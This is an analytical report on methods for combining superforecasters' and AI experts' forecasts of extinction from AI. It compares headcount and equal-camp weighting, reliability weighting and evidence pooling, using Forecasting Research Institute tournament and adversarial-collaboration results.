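An analyst who suspects that people's shared errors come from Effective Altruism might set aside the official camps and group participants by whether they had attended an Effective Altruism meetup. About eight superforecasters and 34 experts had. Weighting the two new camps equally would raise these 42 people's share of the weight from 25% to 50% (own arithmetic), even though the analyst separated them because of their suspected shared errors.

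Several participants also disputed who counted as a superforecaster. In online discussions of the results, one said the organizers had apparently classed them as a superforecaster by mistake. The same person described a group member who believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided it should. Another thought the organizers had not been very strict in selecting superforecasters. Someone else had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

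These are the recollections of a few pseudonymous people, some of whom weren't sure how the organizers had classified them, so they can't show how many labels were wrong. But suppose an analyst decided that eight of the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI question didn't deserve the title. With camps weighted equally, moving them into a third camp would give them a third of the total weight, or 4.2% each, ten times as much as each remaining superforecaster. Under headcount weighting, they would have 6.8% between them whatever the analyst called them. The analyst could still exclude them, and headcount weighting provides no rule for deciding whether to do so.

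### Packing camps and splitting them

Organizers can shift a headcount estimate by recruiting more people from one side, but they can also shift an equal-camp estimate by splitting one side into more camps. With two equal camps, the AI experts have half of the weight. If organizers split them into industry and university camps, the experts would have two thirds. To give them two thirds by headcount, organizers would need to add 147 AI experts to the original 29 (own arithmetic).

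Splitting a camp is also easier to do after the fact. An analyst can try several divisions once the forecasts are in and publish the most convenient one, whereas an organizer has to recruit people before knowing exactly what they will say. Even an honest analyst can do this, since there is nearly always a defensible reason to divide a camp further.

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. They call a candidate a clone if every voter ranks it right next to the original, and they call a voting method independent of clones if adding a clone can't change the outcome except by electing one clone instead of another. The Borda count, in which voters give each candidate one point for every rival they rank lower, fails this test. If three voters prefer Ann to Bob and two prefer Bob to Ann, Ann wins by three points to two. If Bill then enters and every voter ranks him just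 below Bob, Bob beats Ann by seven points to six, although no voter has changed their mind about Ann and Bob.

A flaw of equal-camp weighting is that the estimate depends on how respondents are divided into camps. Splitting the superforecasters into two camps with identical medians lowers it from 1.69% to 1.25%, even though no forecast has changed. The same split has no effect on the estimate when camps are weighted by headcount.

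The comparison with voting theory is limited because the clones there are candidates, while a forecasting study can also have clones among its respondents. Equal-camp weighting limits the influence of those clones if they join an existing camp, but headcount weighting doesn't. Publishing the list of camps before anyone forecasts would prevent most splitting of camps, but the organizers would still have to decide which camps to list.

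## The case for reporting camps separately or weighting them by reliability

Equal-camp weighting and headcount weighting both average forecasts using weights taken from a count. Some researchers would instead publish each camp's figure separately. Others want one figure but would base the weights on evidence of who forecasts well, or would combine the camps' evidence instead of averaging their conclusions.

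### What a merged figure hides

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures for extinction from AI by 2100 are separate medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said people debating AI policy seldom state the probability they start from. Given both groups' figures, readers can say they are more worried than one group or the other, or that both have missed something. He compared this to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations about inflation and growth.

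A merged figure hides disagreement between the camps. The headcount mean is 1.03% and the equal-camp log-odds mean is 1.07%, so an analyst could report "about 1%" under either weighting. Readers couldn't distinguish that from the result of a tournament in which everyone had said 1%, which would leave no dispute to investigate. When one camp says 0.38% and the other 3%, their estimates differ by a factor of eight, and research into which is right might be worth a lot of money.

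Merging the camps also hides who changed their minds. In their first, private forecasts, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the equal-camp mean had fallen from 3.25% to 1.69%. The experts account for 96% of that fall (own arithmetic), though the mean alone makes it look as if both camps became less worried. Karger was wary of reading much into the change, since news about AI safety at the time may have caused it.

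Publishing two figures still involves pooling. The 0.38% figure combines forecasts from 88 people, including several who gave a probability of zero, and counts each person once. Someone must also decide which camps to publish. If the institute had divided participants by whether they had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, readers would have seen a different disagreement. Many readers who see two numbers will probably average them, which gives the camps equal weight.

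### When a decision needs one number

An official deciding whether to fund a precaution can't act on two probabilities at once, so Karger advises trying the decision with each. If the decision is the same at 0.38% and 3%, the official doesn't need to choose which group to trust. Rodriguez had cited Matt Clancy's study of whether scientific research does more good than harm, which gave very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger thought that showing this dependence was the most useful thing anyone could do with the numbers.

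The table applies this test to precautions that are worthwhile only above a certain level of risk. The last column shows how much weight the AI experts' 3% would need for the mean to reach that level (own arithmetic).

| Risk needed to justify the precaution | Using 0.38% | Using 3% | Weight needed on AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Fund | Fund | None |
| 0.5% | Reject | Fund | 5% |
| 1% | Reject | Fund | 24% |
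| 2% | Reject | Fund | 62% |
| 5% | Reject | Reject | No weight is enough |

An official who averages the two figures and funds a precaution justified only by a risk of at least 2% is implicitly giving the experts at least 62% of the weight. The official only has to judge whether the experts deserve that much, not choose an exact weight. Headcount weighting gives them 25% and equal-camp weighting gives them 50%, so the two methods lead to different decisions only when the required risk is between 1.03% and 1.69%.

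The truth may lie outside the range between the two figures, so trying both is not a complete test. Karger objected to weighting the groups partly for this reason, since any set of weights puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". His team's survey of the public shows how much estimates of small probabilities can change. Respondents first gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of several rare events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Karger's team had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how far their estimates would move.

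### Weights based on a track record

The best-known way to weight people by reliability is the classical model of structured expert judgment. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, its hallmark is that analysts weight experts by their performance and check the results against data. They first ask each expert about quantities whose true values they know or will soon learn. If an expert gives a range for each of 20 such quantities, and each range should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, about two true values should fall outside their ranges. The expert's score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If eight values fall outside, the score is below 1% (own arithmetic), and the expert gets little or no weight. The full method also rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving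 vague answers.

Bamber and Aspinall used the classical model in 2013 to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. That is also a long-range question, but glaciologists can be tested on other quantities in their field. There are no closely equivalent quantities for testing forecasters of extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on short-run questions, which gives an analyst little reason to favour either.

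Even with comparable questions, it would take about 100 independent risks, all resolved without a disaster, to get reasonably strong evidence against a forecaster who put each risk at 3% when another put each at 0.38%. The chance that none of the 100 disasters happens is 5% if the first forecaster is right and 68% if the second is (own arithmetic).

Karger's team also hopes to measure skill with small probabilities by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. He tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. She guessed that the chance of someone in the United States dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. An analyst could score people on many such questions and weight their forecasts accordingly. Karger admitted that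 moving from lightning to AI is a big leap, because past deaths give a base rate for lightning and nothing similar exists for AI. Someone who is good at estimating the risk of lightning might still be poor at estimating the risk from AI.

### Whether to trust superforecasters or AI experts

Rodriguez introduced the interview by saying it would cover which group Karger puts the most weight on, but Karger never named one. He said he already had fairly strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament hadn't changed them much. He did give the main argument for each side.

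The best reason to trust the superforecasters is their record of accurate forecasts. Most AI experts have no such record, and knowing how an AI system works is a different skill from estimating how likely it is to kill everyone.

The best reason to trust the AI experts is that the superforecasters earned their record in what Karger called "regular times". If AI is changing the world quickly, past patterns may be a poor guide, and only people at the frontier of research may understand what is coming. Experts and superforecasters also gave almost the same estimate, 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids. This is some evidence that the experts can estimate small probabilities without exaggerating them, though only where there is a historical record.

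Neither camp is a representative sample. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't serious and would "rather do some crossword puzzles". These absences would have moved the camps' medians closer together, so the true gap between experts and superforecasters may be wider than the tournament found.

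In 2022 Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, ranked his sources of AI risk estimates. He put individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on AI risk first, his own group's combined forecasts second and a superforecaster aggregate third. Individual AI experts with good judgment but little practice at forecasting the risk came fourth, although he was unsure and thought they might belong as high as second. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most researchers had incoherent views on a subject they didn't consider part of their job.

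Lifland said he was biased about his own group, but noted that he and the other two founders had taken three of the top four places on one forecasting site, ahead of every superforecaster there. He also cited two superforecaster predictions, on Covid cases and the invasion of Ukraine, that he had thought were wrong in advance. Another forecaster replied that such cases are easy to find after the fact, and that a fair comparison would require choosing the questions beforehand. Lifland agreed that this would be better.

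His ranking would make a large difference to an estimate. Eleven Samotsvety members gave a combined 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. The five who had not been highly engaged in Effective Altruism before joining gave a combined 14%. A takeover need not mean extinction, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38%. But the gap is large enough that an analyst's opinion about who is reliable could easily matter more than the choice between pooling all individuals and weighting camps equally.

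### Combining evidence instead of averaging

Averaging can be wrong even when both camps are equally reliable and agree. If each camp starts with a risk estimate of 1% and finds evidence that raises it to 3%, any weighted average of the two is 3%. But if they found different evidence, someone who knew all of it should put the risk above 3%.

The calculation uses odds. Moving from 1% to 3% means moving from odds of 1/99 to 3/97, so each camp's evidence multiplies the odds by 3.06. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both multiplications apply:

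(1/99) × 3.06 × 3.06 = 0.095, which is a probability of 8.7%

"Independent" here means that someone who already knew whether the disaster would happen could not predict one camp's evidence any better by seeing the other's. If the camps had found the same evidence, the answer would stay at 3%. If half of each camp's evidence, measured in log-odds, were shared, it would be 5.1% (own arithmetic).

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a more general result. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time, then any weighted average of at least two different forecasts is underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate. A well-informed forecaster's predictions vary a lot from one question to the next, because the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecast that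 used everyone's information should vary at least as much, but averaging reduces the variation. Medians have the same problem. The proof applies whether the mean is weighted by headcount or equally by camp, but it assumes calibrated forecasters, and nobody knows whether either camp is calibrated on risks this small.

Analysts usually make up for the confidence lost in averaging by extremizing, which means pushing the average further from the event's prior probability. In practice, they often push it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää and Ungar argue that this is right only if the prior probability was 50%. Where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% already reflects some evidence of rain, so extremizing should raise it rather than discard that evidence by pushing it towards 0%.

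For rare disasters, using the wrong starting point can cause a very large error. Doubling the log-odds of a 3% forecast treats 50% as the starting point and gives 0.1%. Doubling the forecast's distance in log-odds from a 1% starting point gives 8.7%, about 90 times as much (own arithmetic).

Extremizing the tournament's medians could raise or lower the combined estimate, depending on the starting point. The equal-camp log-odds mean is 1.07%. If the camps had independent evidence, a shared starting point below 1.07% would put the combined estimate above that mean, and a higher starting point would put it below. The two camps never agreed on a starting point, so an analyst would have to assume one.

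### How much evidence the camps share

Forecasts alone may not reveal whether people have the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin drawn at random from a pair, one fair and one two-headed. A forecaster who sees the coin land heads once should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in either case, so an analyst has to know what they saw to combine their forecasts correctly.

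Their partial-information framework turns this idea into a model. It treats everything relevant to an event as a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for and some against, and assumes that each forecaster uses only part of it. Forecasts differ because people use different parts. In the simplest version there are N forecasters, each using a share δ of the pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The analyst averages the forecasts on the probit scale, which stretches small and large probabilities much as log-odds do, and multiplies the result by

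γ × √(1−δ) / √(1−γδ), where γ = N/(1+(N−1)λ)

The formula for γ is the same as the one for the effective number of forecasters, but with shared evidence in place of shared error. If two people each use 30% of the evidence and both say 70%, the combined forecast is 70% when their evidence overlaps completely, 77% when half of it overlaps and 92% when none does (own arithmetic). This version assumes a starting probability of 50%, so it would need changing for forecasts of extinction.

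Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters' predictions about 123 world events. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The ordinary mean scored 0.132, the log-odds mean 0.128 and their model 0.123. The model improved on both means, but only slightly. The events were also not especially rare, since 23 of the 123 happened.

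They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Team members are well informed and share what they know, so little evidence goes unused. After months of discussion, the tournament's two camps probably also had much of the same evidence, so a large correction is hard to justify.

A rule that works for combining forecasts within a camp may be wrong for combining them between camps. Keith (1996) raised this problem for climate research in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, published in *Climatic Change*. In *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM*, Ha-Duong (2008) took 16 experts' opinions on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and sorted the experts into schools of thought. The method combines beliefs within each school using a rule suited to people whose evidence overlaps, then combines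 the schools using a rule that assumes only that at least one of them is right. Multiplying the camps' odds, by contrast, treats both camps as sound and adds their evidence together. If superforecasters and AI experts hold rival theories of how AI will develop, multiplying their odds would produce a confidence that neither theory supports, so an analyst should keep both possibilities open.

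## Why the camps disagree, and which weighting each explanation supports

An analyst who knew why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about extinction would know much better how to combine their forecasts. The table pairs five possible explanations with the method each supports.

| Why the camps disagree | What one would expect to see | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a camp share a bias, or joined because of their views | Members rely on the same people and arguments | Equal-camp weighting |
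| Individuals make unrelated errors | A gap no wider than chance would produce | Headcount weighting |
| Each camp has evidence that the other lacks | The gap closes once they share it | Combining the evidence |
| One camp forecasts better | Better scores on questions with known answers | Weighting by reliability |
| The camps have different worldviews, or read the question differently | The same event changes their forecasts differently, or new wording changes the answers | Separate figures |

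More than one explanation may be correct. So far the evidence favours shared errors within camps and different expectations about the distant future. It counts against the idea that the camps disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

### Months of debate

If each camp knew things that the other didn't, exchanging arguments should have brought them closer. The tournament's four months of discussion did not, and Karger and colleagues suspect that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

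Participants gave more practical reasons. One recalled that superforecasters and experts started talking to each other only after months of work, when people were making less effort and nobody had to post on the forum. The same person thought biases on both sides mattered more than this delay, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another doubted comment threads could handle subjects this complex and had wanted to set up calls.

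In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

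Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's views.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

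| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Debate probably caused little of even this small narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

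The researchers considered four possible reasons for the disagreement:

| Possible reason | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Too little engagement, weak participants or misunderstood arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| Different expectations about the years to 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| Different expectations about the longer term | Substantial evidence in favour |
| Different worldviews that go beyond AI | Often connected to the disagreement |

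The verdict on misunderstanding comes largely from a final survey that asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. But a reader noticed at least one omission. The concerned group's list began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary left this out. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize.

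Still, people who can repeat each other's arguments share most of the evidence that can be put into words. Multiplying the two camps' odds, as if their evidence were independent, would count those arguments twice. Multiplying would be more suitable if each side had knowledge it couldn't easily explain, such as a researcher's feel for how AI systems behave, but a debate is a poor way to test whether they do.

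### Camps chosen for their opinions

Each camp has 11 people, so weighting the camps equally or by size gives the same average of their two final medians, which is 10.1% as an arithmetic mean and 1.7% as a log-odds mean. The mean of all 22 individual forecasts is 12.1% (own arithmetic).

The match between the weightings is no reason to trust any of these numbers. The organizers chose sceptics who had given less than 1% in the tournament and concerned participants whom they expected to give more than 10%. If they had recruited 20 concerned participants and two sceptics, with the same group means, the headcount mean would have been 21.7%. With two concerned participants and 20 sceptics, it would have been 2.6%.

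Weighting camps equally is also a problem when people's answers determine their camp, because it gives members of the smaller camp more weight merely for disagreeing with the majority. Suppose 95 people out of 100 put a risk at 0.1% and the other five put it at 20%. The mean across all individuals is 1.1%. An analyst who sorted them by answer and weighted the two camps equally would get 10%, and each of the five would count 19 times as much as each of the others. Agreement within such camps isn't evidence of shared error either, because the analyst grouped people by their answers. The collaboration is therefore much more useful for learning why people disagree than for estimating the risk.

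### Why events before 2030 may not settle it

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best of these into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer ones, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

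To measure how much resolving a crux would reduce disagreement, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In the median pair for this question, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the capabilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, Blake's would stay at about 0.2% and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Averaged over the two cases, their disagreement would shrink by about 1 percentage point out of 22.7, or roughly 5%.

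Sceptics can't expect any crux to change their minds much. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise it to 1%.

If METR did find the capabilities, a combined forecast could still change a lot, depending on the pooling rule. The sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group's would stay at 25%. The mean of the two medians would rise only from 12.6% to 13%, but their log-odds mean would triple, from 1.8% to 5.5% (own arithmetic).

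### Individual errors or shared ones

If everyone's errors were unrelated, the camps' averages would differ only because each camp is a limited sample. Individual forecasts in the tournament had a standard deviation of about 4 log-odds units, so the difference between averages of 88 and 29 unrelated forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.86 (4 × √(1/88 + 1/29)). The camps' medians were 2.1 units apart. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time between averages and about 5% between medians, which are less precise (own arithmetic). Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation.

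Careless guessing is also unlikely. If the sceptics had given low answers in the tournament through carelessness, many of them would have given higher ones when the institute asked again about six months later. Their median was 0.10%, even though the new question counted some permanent collapses as well as extinction. But they may have remembered their earlier answers, and a stable opinion can still be an individual error, since two superforecasters may each be wrong for years for unrelated reasons.

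Whom the participants trusted is better evidence of shared error. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. The sceptics learned most from a question about superforecasters. If the tournament's median superforecaster reached 5% by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

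Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely be responding to whatever new information had persuaded those they trust than simply conforming. That would be reasonable, but it still makes forecasts within a camp dependent on one another. If 11 people would all lower their estimates because three researchers had done so, they probably rely on those researchers already, and any mistake the researchers have made could affect all 11 forecasts.

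Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. A reader of the tournament results had a similar theory about the experts. Joining a long forecasting tournament was an unusual choice for them, and about half dropped out, so those who stayed may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction from AI.

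This theory is speculative, but the institute could test part of it by comparing the first forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed. If openness explains both who took part and what they believed, a larger expert camp recruited the same way would have the same bias. Weighting the camps equally would stop the bias in the combined estimate from growing with the size of the expert camp, but wouldn't remove it.

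### When AI might become dangerous

The two groups disagreed much less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about when. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result and notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years.

The collaboration asked about a group of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median for different periods. The last two columns show the mean with equal weights for the groups and with sceptics outnumbering concerned participants three to one, roughly the ratio of superforecasters to AI experts in the tournament (own arithmetic).

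| Period | Sceptics | Concerned | Mean, equal groups | Mean, three sceptics to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 21.3% | 14.5% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 15.3% |
| Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 32.5% |

(The first three rows don't add up to the last because medians needn't add up.) The choice of weights makes a large difference to the estimated risk before 2100 and a small one over 1,000 years. Equal weighting gives a higher risk than the three-to-one ratio for this century but a lower one for later centuries, because the sceptics are more worried than the other camp about the period after 2100.

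Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

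The sceptics expected some important tasks to still require people, and they expected robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI system would have. The concerned group's median forecast for the probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Many concerned participants thought humans would be an obstacle to almost any goal such a system might have. Sceptics replied that only a small share of possible goals would require killing everyone, and that the argument lacked real examples.

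The two groups expect different futures, and averaging their forecasts can produce one that nobody expects. The mean of their displacement dates is about 2248, two centuries away from either date. Publishing each group's forecasts by period would give an official much more information. Which group is more worried would depend on whether the official was planning for the next 20 years or designing institutions to last for centuries.

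### Different starting points

The institute traced part of the disagreement to worldviews broader than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants more often started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that went extinct on most continents because humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

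Readers questioned whether this last difference is a worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might accept long theoretical arguments about AI while rejecting them elsewhere, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that the debate itself produces the difference, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to the past. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side. In this reader's opinion, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception.

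The institute wants to find out whether the same people would disagree about theoretical arguments in other debates. If so, two people could see the same evidence, reason without error and still give very different forecasts. The number of participants who took each approach would then be weak evidence of which approach is right. An analyst who needed a single number could average the two camps' figures, weighting each by the probability that its approach is correct. Equal weights would be a starting point for someone with no opinion on which approach is correct, but anyone with an opinion should use different weights.

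The working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts the arguments in AI debates on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Only some of these are relevant to estimating a probability. People who differ only over how bad extinction would be should give the same forecast, and no way of weighting their forecasts can settle their moral disagreement.

Causal disagreements can also cut across camps. The adversarial collaboration asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said they would raise it, eight said they would lower it, and four said it would stay the same. Each group included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control it.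 Treating each group as having one view, or publishing only the two group medians, hides this disagreement.

In another of the institute's projects, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024, *Conditional Trees*) interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then rated the resulting 75 questions. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts also put weight on whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. The evidence for this difference is weak because the samples were small.

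Every expert in that project was highly concerned about AI and every superforecaster was relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of someone's view of the risk from the effects of forecasting skill or professional training. This is the main problem, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't solve it. A study could separate these effects if it recruited enough sceptical AI experts and worried superforecasters. If the sceptical experts reasoned like the sceptical superforecasters, profession would be the wrong way to divide people into camps.

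### Which camp has been more accurate

The tournament's 38 resolved questions offer little basis for weighting the camps by reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The camps' results look less equal on the AI questions. Four outcomes concerned AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each camp gave to the actual outcome. The last two columns give the means, calculated for this report using 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the numbers who answered the extinction question.

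| AI result | Super-forecasters | AI experts | Headcount | Equal-camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% | 17.2% |

Equal-camp weighting does better on all four results because it gives more influence to the experts, who were less surprised. But even the experts thought these results unlikely, and no average of the two camps' forecasts could have been more accurate than the experts' own. The four results are also nearly a single observation, since they all reflect the rapid improvement of the same kind of AI system.

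On the two climate technology questions, headcount weighting was more accurate than equal-camp weighting. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. With 89 superforecasters and nine climate experts, headcount weighting gives $4.41 and equal-camp weighting gives $4.00. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with forecasts of 0.35 million under headcount weighting and 0.46 million under equal-camp weighting (own arithmetic). Equal-camp weighting was more accurate on four of these questions and less accurate on two, which is no basis for preferring it in general.

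Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This seems to support the sceptics' expectation that the world changes slowly, but the institute attributes the result partly to the choice of questions. Many of them, though not those about AI benchmarks, asked about unlikely events or things that change little from year to year.

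More accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks either. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates for 2100 were all close to zero.

The scores are a reason to be wary of adding the public as a third equal camp. The educated members of the public whom the institute surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Weighting camps by reliability would give them much less than a third of the total weight.

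### Different readings of the question

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. In the tournament's survey of the public, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. The median estimate for extinction from AI fell about as sharply. Readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples caused the drop.

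An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge, and imagined superforecasters' estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. With those factors, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 263,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 333,000 (own arithmetic). The camps would nearly agree, with the experts slightly less worried. Equal-camp weighting would then lower the combined estimate slightly instead of raising it by more than half.

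The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a different problem with wording. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it reported one result after critics objected. The panel's 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 was a forecast of the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, not the probability of that scenario. Every panelist could expect 23% of their colleagues to choose it, and most of the rest to choose a slower scenario, without thinking rapid progress likely. Averaging such answers with ordinary probabilities would be a mistake under any weighting.

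Forecasters can also read the same question differently because of what they already expect. A worried forecaster asked to suppose that an AI system resists being shut down may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that only technically meets the definition. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration raised this objection to the METR question, because a model could satisfy it with very weak versions of the capabilities.

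More precise definitions remove some of the disagreement, but most of it remains. The collaboration also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which avoids arguments over whether a few people would survive. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The ratio between the groups was about 170 for existential catastrophe and 32 for this question (own arithmetic), so part of the original disagreement was about how hard it is to kill everyone.

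### Testing the two weightings

Analysts could compare the accuracy of headcount and equal-camp weighting on questions that resolve over the next few years, including the many tournament questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Weighting by headcount (75% superforecasters, 25% experts) gives a mean of 3%, and weighting the camps equally gives 5%.

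Comparing the two weightings directly in this way would take many questions. If the right probability were 5% for every question and the other weighting always gave 3%, about 400 independent questions would be needed for ten-to-one evidence in favor of the better method. A difference between 26% and 32%, as on the QuALITY question, would still require more than 250 (own arithmetic). LEAP can supply new questions quickly, but its camps often agree, so the two weightings often give similar results.

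Measuring the shared errors directly would take fewer questions. Once a question has resolved, an analyst can calculate each person's error and how much error the members of each camp shared. With 38 independent questions and forecasts as spread out as those on extinction, a 90% interval for a within-camp correlation of 0.1 would run from about 0.06 to 0.17 (own arithmetic). Headcount weighting is more accurate only when the correlation is below about 0.02, so even this rough measurement could be enough to choose between the two weightings.

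The 38 resolved questions are less informative than that, because several of them depend on the same developments. The analyst would also have to assume that errors on questions about the next few years resemble errors on questions about 2100, which is doubtful. The 2030 questions could at least show whether the errors that camp members share grow as the forecast horizon lengthens from three years to eight.
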